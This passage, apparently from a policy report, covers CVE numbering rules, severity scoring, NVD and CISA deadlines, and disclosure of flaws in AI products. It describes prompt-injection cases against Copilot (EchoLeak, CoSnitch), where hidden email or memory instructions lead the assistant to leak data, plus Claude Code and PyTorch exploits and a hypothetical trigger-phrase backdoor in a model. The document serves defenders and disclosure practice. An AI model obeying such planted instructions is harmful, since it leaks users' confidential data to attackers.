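To save time, CNAs of last resort can skip writing advisories and notifying suppliers outside the program, so a finder who gets an identifier from one can't assume that the supplier knows about the flaw. At the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where nobody was clearly responsible for assigning identifiers. He warned that growing queues and shorter disclosure deadlines could create bottlenecks, which may make the 72-hour limit hard to meet.

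### Reserving a number before the flaw is public

The CVE Program sets no disclosure deadline. Each CNA must publish its own policy, and the finder's deadline applies whether or not an identifier is ready.

CNAs should assign an identifier even if no fix exists, because users of an unpatched product also need a name for the problem. They should do the same for products the supplier no longer supports. The record then has the tag "unsupported-when-assigned", so the owner of an old robot knows not to wait for a patch.

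A CNA can reserve an identifier during the embargo and publish the record later. OpenAI often reserves one once it has confirmed a flaw and begun work on it, and gives the number to the finder. The finder and downstream suppliers can then include it in their draft advisories. The year in the number may be the year the CNA reserved it, so a flaw that becomes public in February 2027 can have a 2026 identifier.

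A CNA may not use CVE identifiers to track flaws that it expects to stay secret. If nobody discloses a flaw, the CNA must reject its identifier, which marks the identifier as unusable.

### How many identifiers to assign

A report can describe several vulnerabilities, each of which can affect hundreds of products. To count them, CNAs mainly consider whether each problem can be fixed separately. The table applies the counting rules to small examples.

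| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| A robot's app has a weak password check and an unrelated memory error | Two, because the supplier can fix each separately |
| A memory error occurs only when a calculation overflows first | One, because the two problems depend on each other |
| The CNA cannot tell whether two problems are separately fixable | One |
| Three chatbots contain the same faulty library | One, which all three share |
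| Three suppliers make the same mistake in code they wrote separately | Three |
| The CNA cannot tell whether three products share the faulty code | Three |
| A message format can be used safely, but two robots use it unsafely | Two, one for each robot |
| A message format has no safe way to use it, and two robots use it | One, for the format |
| A robot maker installs a repaired version of a library | No new one; its advisory cites the library's identifier |
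| A first repair leaves part of the flaw open | The old one or a new one, as the CNA judges best |

Under the rules, a CNA should assign one identifier if it is unsure whether two problems can be fixed separately, but several if it is unsure whether products share code. It can correct either choice later by splitting or merging identifiers.

These rules make the number of identifiers a poor measure of how many people are at risk. A flaw in a library that a thousand AI products use gets one identifier, while separate mistakes in three little-used apps get three. With a single identifier for the library, customers also have to find out which of their products contain it.

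### What the record contains

A CVE record must contain:

- at least one product that is affected or may be, identified by details such as its supplier, name and versions
- the type or cause of the flaw, preferably from the CWE catalogue
- a description in English
- at least one public reference about the flaw, other than the record itself
- any tags that apply, such as the one for flaws that exist only in hosted services.

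The record should also name the repaired versions. Since August, a CNA that cannot yet determine the cause may publish the record without it and add it later. A severity score is optional. The description must not credit anyone, but the record has an optional field for credits, so the finder should tell the CNA how she wants her name to appear.

The public reference is usually the supplier's or finder's advisory. It must be online by the time the CVE record is published, because the record is not allowed to be the only place where a flaw is first disclosed.

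Once a CNA makes public an identifier it assigned, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If it misses the 72-hour limit, its Root can have a CNA of last resort publish the record. If someone else makes the identifier public, the CNA should publish within 72 hours of finding out. Until the record is published, people who look up the identifier see only that it is reserved.

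### Severity scores

Most records include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and anything above that is "critical". In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the basic score adds two parts:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A measure the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for serious harm, 0.22 for limited harm and 0 for none. V depends on how the attacker reaches the product (0.85 over a network, 0.55 from the computer itself), and K on how complex the attack is (0.77 for a simple one). P depends on what access the attacker needs beforehand (0.85 for none), and U on whether another person has to do something (0.62 if so, 0.85 if not). The scorer adds the two parts, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up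 to one decimal place. A variant of the formula covers flaws whose effects spread beyond the vulnerable component.

The answers require judgment, especially for libraries. The table shows the scoring for the earlier example of a library that runs code hidden in a model file, assuming serious harm of all three kinds.

| How the scorer describes the attack | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
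| A user opens a file stored on the computer | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 |
| A user opens a file, and the scorer counts the attack as coming over the network | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| An online service loads uploaded files automatically | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |

The same coding mistake can therefore be rated "high" or "critical", depending on how the scorer expects people to use the library. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the office's evaluators scored vulnerabilities independently, and their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that someone checks every score twice. Specialists probably agree more often than those evaluators did, but they also have to guess when an advisory doesn't explain how an attack works.

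At the July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a score directly. Models may do better if they assess each part of the score against its written definition. A finder who uses a model can ask for these separate assessments, check them and send them with the score, so the supplier can see which ones it disagrees with.

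### Corrections, disputes and rejections

CNAs should update a record when important information changes, such as the availability of a fix. They can also reject a published record if they find that there is no vulnerability, the identifier is wrong or another record already covers the flaw. When merging duplicates, a CNA should consider which identifier came first and which one people use most. The CNA must explain a rejection, because someone who finds the old identifier in an advisory needs to know what happened to it.

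Anyone can dispute whether a vulnerability exists, the assignment of an identifier or the content of a record. The parties should try to settle the dispute themselves before using the program's formal procedure. If a record remains disputed, as Ray's did, program members who display it must include the "disputed" tag and the explanation, but makers of scanning tools who are not members don't have to.

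Disputes over which CNA should assign an identifier go to the lowest body that oversees both CNAs. For example, a dispute between two companies under ENISA would go to ENISA. If the dispute is about the wording of a CNA's scope and the Roots cannot settle it, the CVE Board decides.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were assigning CVE identifiers for their own products long before the current AI boom. OpenAI has since joined the program. It assigns identifiers mainly for exploitable flaws that outsiders report in software it distributes, and it excludes jailbreaks and misconfigurations. In April 2026, a CISA official said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should play a larger part in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Finders can check the program's list of partners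 for AI companies that are CNAs and their scopes.

A scope limited to a company's own products does not let it number the flaws its models find in other people's software. OpenAI's policy would not cover the PHP flaw that its model found, for example. The program has announced a trial of a wider role, described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. It lets leading AI companies assign identifiers for flaws that they discover in others' products, with limits that depend on the supplier:

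- If the supplier is a CNA, or the program's list names it under another CNA, the AI company may not assign an identifier.
- If the product's security policy names a CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless its terms make this impossible.
- If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company must tell it that it can choose one. The AI company can assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

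The 72 hours appear to start when the AI company contacts the supplier. The AI company must still follow a coordinated disclosure process, so the 72 hours are not a disclosure deadline. If Anthropic took part, for instance, a maintainer who missed the 72 hours would still have the 30 or 45 days allowed by the policy Anthropic will apply from January.

A volunteer who has never dealt with the CVE Program may still struggle to choose a CNA in three days. The choice matters because the CNA that assigns the identifier usually writes the record and can add a severity score. An AI company has a reason to overstate severity because it wants credit for serious discoveries, and outside assessors have found that Claude rated flaws too highly. The pilot requires a person to validate each finding, but the company has to check the severity only "where practical". A maintainer who disagrees with the record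 can ask for a correction or dispute it.

The pilot also requires reproducible evidence, a check for duplicates and, where feasible, a proposed fix. Companies must identify the product by linking to its code repository or a download, which helps distinguish AI libraries with similar names. The program recommends testing widely used products and those whose suppliers do not respond or have no CNA. Companies should also provide the answers used to set an SSVC priority.

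After six months, the program will review the pilot and decide whether to continue, change or end it. The program announced the pilot shortly before August 2026, so results are unlikely before early 2027. Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws by November, which shows why existing CNAs might want help. The review will need to show that the pilot reduced the CNAs' work rather than just giving them more records to correct.

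### How many records 2026 has produced

The program published 48,171 CVE records in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 rose during the year. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected 50,000. In April, Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, predicted 70,135. The September forecast cited at the start was 96,000, about twice the 2025 total.

| | Records published in 2026 | Average per day since the previous row |
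|---|---|---|
| By mid-April | 18,247 | 174 since 1 January |
| By mid-September | More than 67,000 | About 315 |

The total had passed FIRST's forecast with more than three months of the year left. The number of CNAs also grew, from 502 at the end of March to more than 530 by August, so some of the growth in the total comes from more organisations recording flaws that might previously have gone unrecorded. The new CNAs are unlikely to explain most of a rise this large, but it is impossible to tell from the totals how much of it comes from AI.

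### Cuts at the National Vulnerability Database

A new CVE record reaches the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) within about an hour. NIST, which runs the database, traditionally added a severity score and a standardised list of affected products to every record, a step it calls enrichment. Many scanning tools compare the product list with the software installed on a customer's computers.

Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed. NIST hired new analysts in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, but the backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that NIST had no strategic plan for the National Vulnerability Database and had never enriched more than 5,000 records in a month during the period it studied. It estimated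 that NIST could have enriched only about 5,300 a month even if every analyst had been trained and had worked only on enrichment. Keeping up with 96,000 new records a year would require enriching 8,000 a month.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database (NIST, 2026). It now prioritizes certain groups, including known exploited vulnerabilities and flaws in critical software. Other records still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST moved almost the whole backlog from before March 2026 into this category. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the CNA has provided one. Harold Booth of NIST explained that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

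Many AI libraries probably fall outside the priority groups. NIST's original list of critical software has categories such as operating systems, web browsers and network security tools, but none for machine-learning libraries. A flaw in a model-loading library could therefore lack a NIST product list until attackers exploit it. Some scanners would miss the flaw even though its CVE record is public and correct.

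Maintainers can reduce this risk by giving the CNA exact version ranges and package names. Anyone can also email NIST to request enrichment, though NIST enriches records on request only as its resources allow. CISA adds much of the same information to CVE records through its Vulnrichment program, so security teams can often use CISA's data instead. The inspector general judged that this duplication had wasted about $200,000 since May 2024.

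Nearly 80% of CNAs already provided severity scores in August 2025, which limits the effect of losing a second score. However, suppliers can underestimate their own flaws. *Policy Pulse* describes a flaw in Citrix network equipment that the company disclosed on 30 June 2026 as a way to crash the product. On 14 August, the security company watchTowr Labs showed that an attacker could use it to take control without logging in. NIST's analysts might also have missed this, since they work only from public information. An independent score is most useful when outsiders have enough detail to question the supplier's account.

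NIST hopes AI can help with enrichment. In August it asked for advice on using AI to modernise the database (Nextgov/FCW, *NIST wants to outfit the National Vulnerability Database with AI*, 2026). It also asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). By September it had a workflow of AI agents to present, as advertised in *ITL AI Webinar* (2026).

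Research presented at the July forum suggests that people will still need to check the CWE types such agents choose. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE type. They often chose the right family of weaknesses but the wrong type within it. Some of these apparent mistakes could be errors in his data, which came partly from the NVD itself.

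### Known exploited vulnerabilities and federal deadlines

Since 2021, CISA has kept a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Catalog of flaws that attackers have used. It had 1,685 entries on 27 August 2026. A flaw must have a CVE identifier to be listed.

The catalogue now helps determine how quickly US federal civilian agencies must fix their systems. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced two earlier directives with a single one. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

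1. Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV Catalog?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

For every CVE identifier, CISA publishes whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the attack can be automated and whether it gives total control. Each federal agency determines whether its own system is exposed. According to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, the deadline can be three, 14 or 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. If all four are true, the agency has three days and must also check whether attackers have already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder.

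Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines. CISA's catalogue already reflected the new system in August, when *Policy Pulse* counted 11 new entries over four days. Six had a three-day deadline and five had a 14-day deadline.

The flaw in the LiteLLM gateway allowed automated attacks and total control. If it is in the catalogue, an agency would have three days to fix it on a gateway open to the internet, but could have longer if the gateway was on an internal network.

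Three days is much faster than organisations usually manage. Paubox, an email security company, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days. However, at one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The directive may therefore be practical if agencies use the time they save on minor flaws to fix urgent ones.

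Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The law firm notes that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or attacks that begin before CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. Both situations are likely when a finder publishes on a short deadline and the supplier is late with a patch.

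The directive does not directly bind private companies, but some will have to meet similar rules. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, responded in June by announcing that its own new vulnerability rules would become mandatory from 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A company that wants to sell a hosted AI model to federal agencies may therefore need to fix flaws faster than its other customers require.

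### Advisories that software can read

A CVE record for a library does not list every product that contains the library. Customers often check for the library in a product's software bill of materials, a list of the product's components, but this list cannot show whether the product uses the faulty part of the library.

Suppliers can use the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format that customers' software can read, to report which products a vulnerability affects. A CSAF file has three main parts: details about the advisory and its revisions, a list of products and versions, and an entry for each vulnerability. The entry marks each product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation, and can include the remedy. A notice that mainly gives this status is called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document.

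Suppose a manufacturer sells 12 kinds of robot that contain the faulty model-loading library, but only three load files from outside. A customer's scanner would flag all 12, but the manufacturer can publish a CSAF file marking nine as not affected so that the customer can concentrate on the other three. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's analysis, and a wrong "not affected" could leave a vulnerable robot in use.

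This works only if the customer's software can match the names in different files. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the July forum that inconsistent product names and missing identifiers lead to false alarms and manual work. She recommended package URLs, standard strings that give a software package's type, name and version. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot of another approach, in which suppliers record how an upstream flaw affects their own products directly in that flaw's CVE record. Customers could then find several suppliers' answers in one place.

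### Funding and control since April 2025

The CVE Program is used worldwide, but in April 2025 it depended on a single US government contract with MITRE, which runs the program. That month, MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it within hours. A CISA official later blamed a contracting review for the delay and said that operations had continued without disruption.

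CISA remains the CVE program's only federal sponsor. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response work, said that "contracts and funding for the CVE program are secure" but gave no details. Without a published contract length or budget, other governments and companies have little information to plan with.

Two members of Congress proposed writing the program into law. According to Government Executive, their proposal would have required a modernisation plan and created a 15-member board to set policy. CISA, NIST and the Top-Level Roots would have had permanent seats, while representatives of industry, universities, researchers and foreign governments would have had rotating seats. The House Rules Committee did not allow a vote on the proposal in July 2026. Cerkovnik thought legal recognition could help preserve support for the program, but warned that detailed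 rules could make the program harder to change. She gave the AI researcher pilot as an example, since the program might want to bring AI specialists into its leadership.

European organisations have taken on more of the CVE programme's work. ENISA became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and now wants to become a Top-Level Root with the same standing as CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of CNAs are European. One of them, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), moved from MITRE's oversight to ENISA's. In *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA*, DIVD cited US budget cuts and shifting priorities, and argued that disclosure should not depend on one organisation in one country.

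This change spreads responsibility without creating competing numbers. ENISA also runs the European Vulnerability Database, which assigns its own identifiers but relies on CVE identifiers to show which flaw each entry describes. If the CVE Program stopped, the European database would lose one of its main sources.

The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which Luxembourg's computer emergency centre CIRCL launched in April 2025, gives each participating organisation its own prefix and lets it issue numbers without asking a central body. It includes existing CVE numbers under the prefix 0, so users can keep using them. GCVE could keep working if a single sponsor withdrew, but two organisations can more easily give the same flaw different numbers, which the CVE Program's right of first refusal is meant to prevent. For now, a finder who wants the widest range of tools to recognise a flaw should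 request a CVE identifier, and can also add a GCVE number.

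## Flaws in AI services, agents and model files already in use

How an AI product reaches its users determines who can apply a fix and what may remain afterwards.

| How the AI reaches users | Who applies the fix | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, such as Microsoft Copilot | The supplier, for everyone | Anything an attacker stole, or planted in users' accounts |
| Installed agent, such as Claude Code | Each user, or an automatic update | Old versions on computers that do not update |
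| Library that loads model files, such as PyTorch | Users and every downstream supplier | Products tied to an old version |
| Open-weight model, which anyone can download | Whoever runs a copy | Old copies and modified versions |

### Hosted services: who finds out?

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. An outsider could hide instructions in an email, and if Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak the company's confidential data. Researchers called it a zero-click flaw because the worker did not have to click on anything.

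Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft had begun repairs by April, finished them on its own servers in May and disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

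Microsoft could have fixed Copilot without telling anyone, since customers had nothing to install. But under Rule 4.2.2.2 of the CVE Program, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess their risk.

EchoLeak met the first condition because it could expose a company's private files. It arguably met the second too, since a company that had used Copilot before May might want to check its records for signs of theft. A flaw that only reveals a chatbot's hidden instructions would usually meet neither. A flaw that briefly exposes customers' passwords meets the second condition even after it is repaired, because customers still have to change them.

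The rule is a recommendation, and the CNA judges what counts as significant harm. For a hosted service, the CNA is often the supplier itself. If it decides that the harm was minor, outsiders may never learn of the decision and so have no chance to question it.

When every affected product is a hosted service, the CVE record must have the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Version numbers are of little use in such records. The copy of EchoLeak's record in GCVE's database has only a dash where the version should be. The CVE rules also allow dates, and the date of the fix would help customers more because they could use it to work out how long they were exposed.

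The four large AI suppliers differ in which flaws they assign CVE identifiers to. Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would issue identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers do not need to act. It has done so repeatedly for Copilot, including for the information leaks described in STAR Labs' *Microsoft Copilot* (2026) and *Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge)* (2026). Google adopted a similar policy for critical Google Cloud flaws in November 2024, but that policy does not cover every flaw in its consumer chatbot.

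OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers mainly for software it distributes, so it may fix a leak in the hosted ChatGPT service without assigning one. Anthropic has issued identifiers for its installed coding agent, but its bounty rules do not promise a public advisory for any flaw. Comparing these companies with Microsoft by number of CVE records would therefore make Microsoft look worse, partly because it discloses more of its flaws.

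### CoSnitch and the meaning of "no customer action"

In December 2025 the security company Varonis reported another set of Copilot flaws, which it called CoSnitch. According to the United Nations University, Microsoft fixed the flaws and published them as CVE-2026-24301 on 18 August 2026. The flaws could let an attacker make Copilot run instructions automatically, leak data and save false instructions in its memory of the user. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) lists their severity as 8.8.

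Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that customers don't need to do anything to resolve the flaw. But UNU reports that planted instructions survived password changes and moves to a new device, and that the only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand. Both can be true, because Microsoft's repair stops new attacks but may not have removed instructions planted before August. CoSnitch is a good example of the second condition in rule 4.2.2.2 because users have a reason to check their accounts.

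Microsoft rated SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw published in June 2026, as critical, although its numerical score was only 6.5. A company that ranks flaws by score alone would treat it as medium. The Next Web attributes the lower score to the single click the attack needed.

### Installed agents: three flaws in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent that developers install on their own computers, reads settings stored in the project a developer opens. These settings may come from a stranger. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, described three ways a stranger's settings could harm the developer.

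| Effect | Reported | Fixed | Advisory | Days to fix | Severity | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands ran after a vague warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August | 29 August | 36 | 8.7 | None |
| Commands ran before the developer could answer the warning | 3 September 2025 | 22 September | 3 October | 19 | 8.7 | CVE-2025-59536 |
| Claude Code sent the developer's account key to a stranger | 28 October 2025 | 28 December | 21 January 2026 | 61 | 5.3 | CVE-2026-21852 |

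The Hacker News (2026), which gives the severity scores, dates each fix to the following month. The earlier dates may be when the fixes were finished, and the later ones when they were released. By either set of dates, Anthropic met a 90-day deadline in all three cases.

The flaw with the vague warning has the same score as CVE-2025-59536 but no CVE identifier. Anthropic responded by making the warning clearer, so it may have seen the problem as one of informed consent. It published an advisory on GitHub, but a scanner that looks up only CVE identifiers would miss the flaw.

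Donenfeld and Vanunu waited until all three flaws were fixed, then published the full details together on 25 February 2026. Users therefore had 156 days to install the fix for CVE-2025-59536 before the full details appeared, compared with the 30 days Anthropic will allow users of other suppliers' software from January.

Claude Code updates itself by default, but some companies turn this off so they can test new versions first. These companies need to track version numbers themselves, because scanners don't reliably detect Claude Code flaws. In August 2026 the security company Expel tested three leading scanners on three of these flaws, including the two with identifiers above. The scanners covered four of the nine combinations of scanner and flaw.

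Expel also found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the more than 1,250 AI-related CVE records it tracks. It counts public demonstrations and predicted risk as evidence, so the share exploited in real attacks is probably lower.

### Model files: the PyTorch flaw

PyTorch is a library for building and running AI models. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that PyTorch's traditional file format contains a small program that rebuilds the model when someone opens the file. PyTorch added a safe mode that was supposed to load only the model's numbers, but Ji'an Zhou and Li'shuo Song of Alibaba Cloud found that a tampered file could still run an attacker's code in this mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 for severity and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected.

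PyTorch 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, fixed the flaw, but the advisory did not appear until 18 April, 79 days later. For users, this was much like a silent fix. It is unclear when the finders reported the flaw, or whether PyTorch's developers knew in January how serious it was.

PyTorch's release announcement mentioned security, because version 2.6 also made safe mode the default. Users who had already turned safe mode on would have seen little reason to update quickly, even though they were relying on the broken feature. The new default could also stop older programs from working, which gave other users a reason to delay the update.

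Downstream suppliers also had to act. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had earlier fixed a similar flaw of its own by turning on PyTorch's safe mode. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, a copy of vLLM's advisory, explains that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6. vLLM installed version 2.5.1 by default, according to Corgea, so people who followed the official instructions were still exposed.

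Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of the finders' talk, reports that such fixed version requirements left users at risk long after PyTorch had a patch. Red Hat's *Bug 2360999 (CVE-2025-32434)* (2025) shows that the company, which sells software built from open-source projects, began tracking the flaw 13 minutes after its publication and linked it to 15 other entries. Earlier private notice might have given such companies time to prepare, but it would have widened the embargo.

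Some users could not move to version 2.6. One asked on PyTorch's developer forum whether copying a single code change into version 2.1.2 would be enough. Maintainers can save users this guesswork by naming the exact change in the advisory.

In January 2026 PyTorch published another flaw in safe mode, which Zhou also found and version 2.10.0 fixed. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates it high severity. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the operating system's PyTorch 2.6.0 package as vulnerable in mid-2026. Anyone who had moved to 2.6.0 to avoid the 2025 flaw needed to update again.

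### Open-weight models nobody can recall

PyTorch could protect users from tampered files without recalling them, because an updated library no longer runs the code inside them. A library update does not fix a flaw in a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. The publisher can release a corrected model, but people who downloaded the old one still have it, and many will have made modified versions by training it further or compressing it.

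The publisher can still replace the download, warn users on the model's page and ask hosting sites to flag copies. It can also publish hashes of the affected files so users can check their copies. A matching hash confirms that a copy is affected, but a modified copy can have a different hash and still contain the flaw.

Suppose a finder discovers that a popular model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Whoever planted this backdoor already knows about it, so a long embargo mainly keeps users from learning about it. The finder could give the publisher and the main hosting site a short time to prepare a replacement and a warning, then publicly name the affected files.

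Deciding whether to publish the phrase itself is harder. Publishing it would let users filter it out, but other attackers could start using it. Withholding it for a while makes sense if users can switch to a clean model quickly. If they can't, filtering out the phrase may be their only protection.

### Four cases against the 90-day deadline

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix | Within 90 days? |
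|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90 to 150 | Almost certainly not |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 19 | Yes |
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | Unclear | 29 January 2025 | 18 April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 | No |

The ranges for EchoLeak and CoSnitch allow for any day in the months given. EchoLeak met the deadline only if Aim reported it on January 31 and Microsoft finished on May 1.

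Microsoft took much longer to fix Copilot, which it could repair for everyone at once, than Anthropic took to fix a tool that users have to update. Delivering the fix evidently did not cause Microsoft's delay. Microsoft may have had to change several connected services without breaking them, but four cases from three suppliers are too few to show that hosted services are generally slower to fix.

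Aim and Varonis both waited for Microsoft before publishing. If they had published on day 90, customers could have protected themselves only by restricting Copilot or switching it off. This is a good argument for patience with hosted services, but waiting also left customers using Copilot for months without knowing of a serious flaw. A finder can partly solve this by publishing a notice without technical details, as Project Zero does, so that cautious customers can restrict the service early.

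Shorter deadlines would be difficult for Anthropic too. The company took 61 days to repair the medium-severity flaw that exposed developers' account keys, while its new policy will normally give other suppliers at most 59 days to fix such a flaw.

### What "fixed" means for a model

Since EchoLeak, finders have kept discovering new ways to get private data out of Copilot. Varonis reported one, Reprompt, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several more, patched under CVE-2026-24299. SearchLeak and CoSnitch followed. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three further methods, together named ReLeak.

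Microsoft's patches blocked specific attack routes, but the model still could not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text written by a stranger. According to the blog HackingPassion, OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". A supplier that says it has fixed such a flaw should therefore explain what it has changed.

| What the supplier changed | What the finder can check | Is the flaw fixed? |
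|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the reported example | Whether reworded versions still work | Probably not |
| Retraining makes the model harder to fool | How often the attack works now | Partly |
| The application blocks the harmful effect | Whether data can leave even if the model obeys the attacker | Yes, for that effect |

Retraining also produces a new version of the model, which may have its own weaknesses. Customers may keep using the old version because they have already tested their products with it. The advisory should identify which versions include the improvement and when the supplier will withdraw the others.

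It is better to start the usual disclosure deadline on the day of the report than to wait for a complete fix, which might never come. The supplier would have until the deadline to block the harmful effect, for example by stopping the assistant from sending data to unknown addresses. Retraining can continue after publication.

The main objection is that the supplier of a model can't add such limits to other companies' applications, so publication could expose products whose makers have done nothing. The finder can reduce this risk by publishing the type of weakness and its effect, but not the exact text of a working attack. Omitting the text also makes the finding harder for other researchers to check, so the finder could share it privately with suppliers who need to test their own products.

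### Testing a fix when the output varies

Because a language model's output varies between runs, one failed attack proves very little. If an attack still works with probability r on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is:

(1 − r)^n

For example, an attack that still works 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. A tester who stopped after ten attempts could easily report that the flaw was fixed when it was not.

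| How often the attack still works | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The finder and supplier should run the same number of attempts before and after the fix, with the same model version and settings. They should also vary the attack's wording, since the formula covers only repeats of one attack. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter partly because it read like an ordinary business request.

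An attack that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker sends it to 500 workers, it has a 99% chance of working on at least one of them. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts certain attacks only if they work at least half the time. This threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it is far too lenient for testing whether a flaw is fixed.

Limits built into ordinary code are easier to test because the tester does not need to guess how an attacker might phrase an email. The tester can assume that the attacker has fooled the model completely, then check whether the application still refuses to send the data. Most of the defences that failed in EchoLeak were limits of this kind, including controls on links and on loading external images.

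### Protection until the fix arrives

Suppliers and customers can reduce the risk while they wait. Switching off the affected tool is the most reliable protection, since a model that can't send email, for example, can't leak data that way. It is also the most disruptive, because customers lose a feature they may depend on.

Narrower permissions limit the damage while keeping the product usable. A company can let an assistant read only the files a task needs, or require a person to approve risky actions. Expel recommends that companies using Claude Code set central rules that developers cannot change, such as a ban on destructive commands or on reading stored passwords. Approval works less well if people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

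After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. A company could use the option for staff who handle sensitive files and let Copilot keep using outside messages for everyone else.

Filters are quick to add, but they are weaker because attackers can reword their instructions, so they are best used with one of the other protections. For model files, the AI project Ultralytics warned its users about the PyTorch flaw in a *Community Notice*, which advised those who could not update to assess their own risk and load files only from official, trusted sources.

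Advice about temporary workarounds can also reveal the flaw. If a supplier tells customers to turn off image loading during an embargo, attackers will know where to look. The supplier can avoid this for a hosted service by making the change itself, but for installed products it has to decide whether protecting customers earlier is worth the risk of alerting attackers.

### One model inside many products

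Companies often build products on another company's model. In January 2026 Microsoft turned on Anthropic's Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers, according to HackingPassion. A finder who gets such a product to leak data may not know which company can fix it.

She can learn more by changing one part at a time, if the products allow it. If the attack works in the same application with a different model, the application is probably at fault. If it works with the same model in unrelated applications, the model's supplier and the companies whose applications she tested all need the report. If she can't tell whether the model or the application is at fault, she can report the flaw to both companies and tell each that the other knows.

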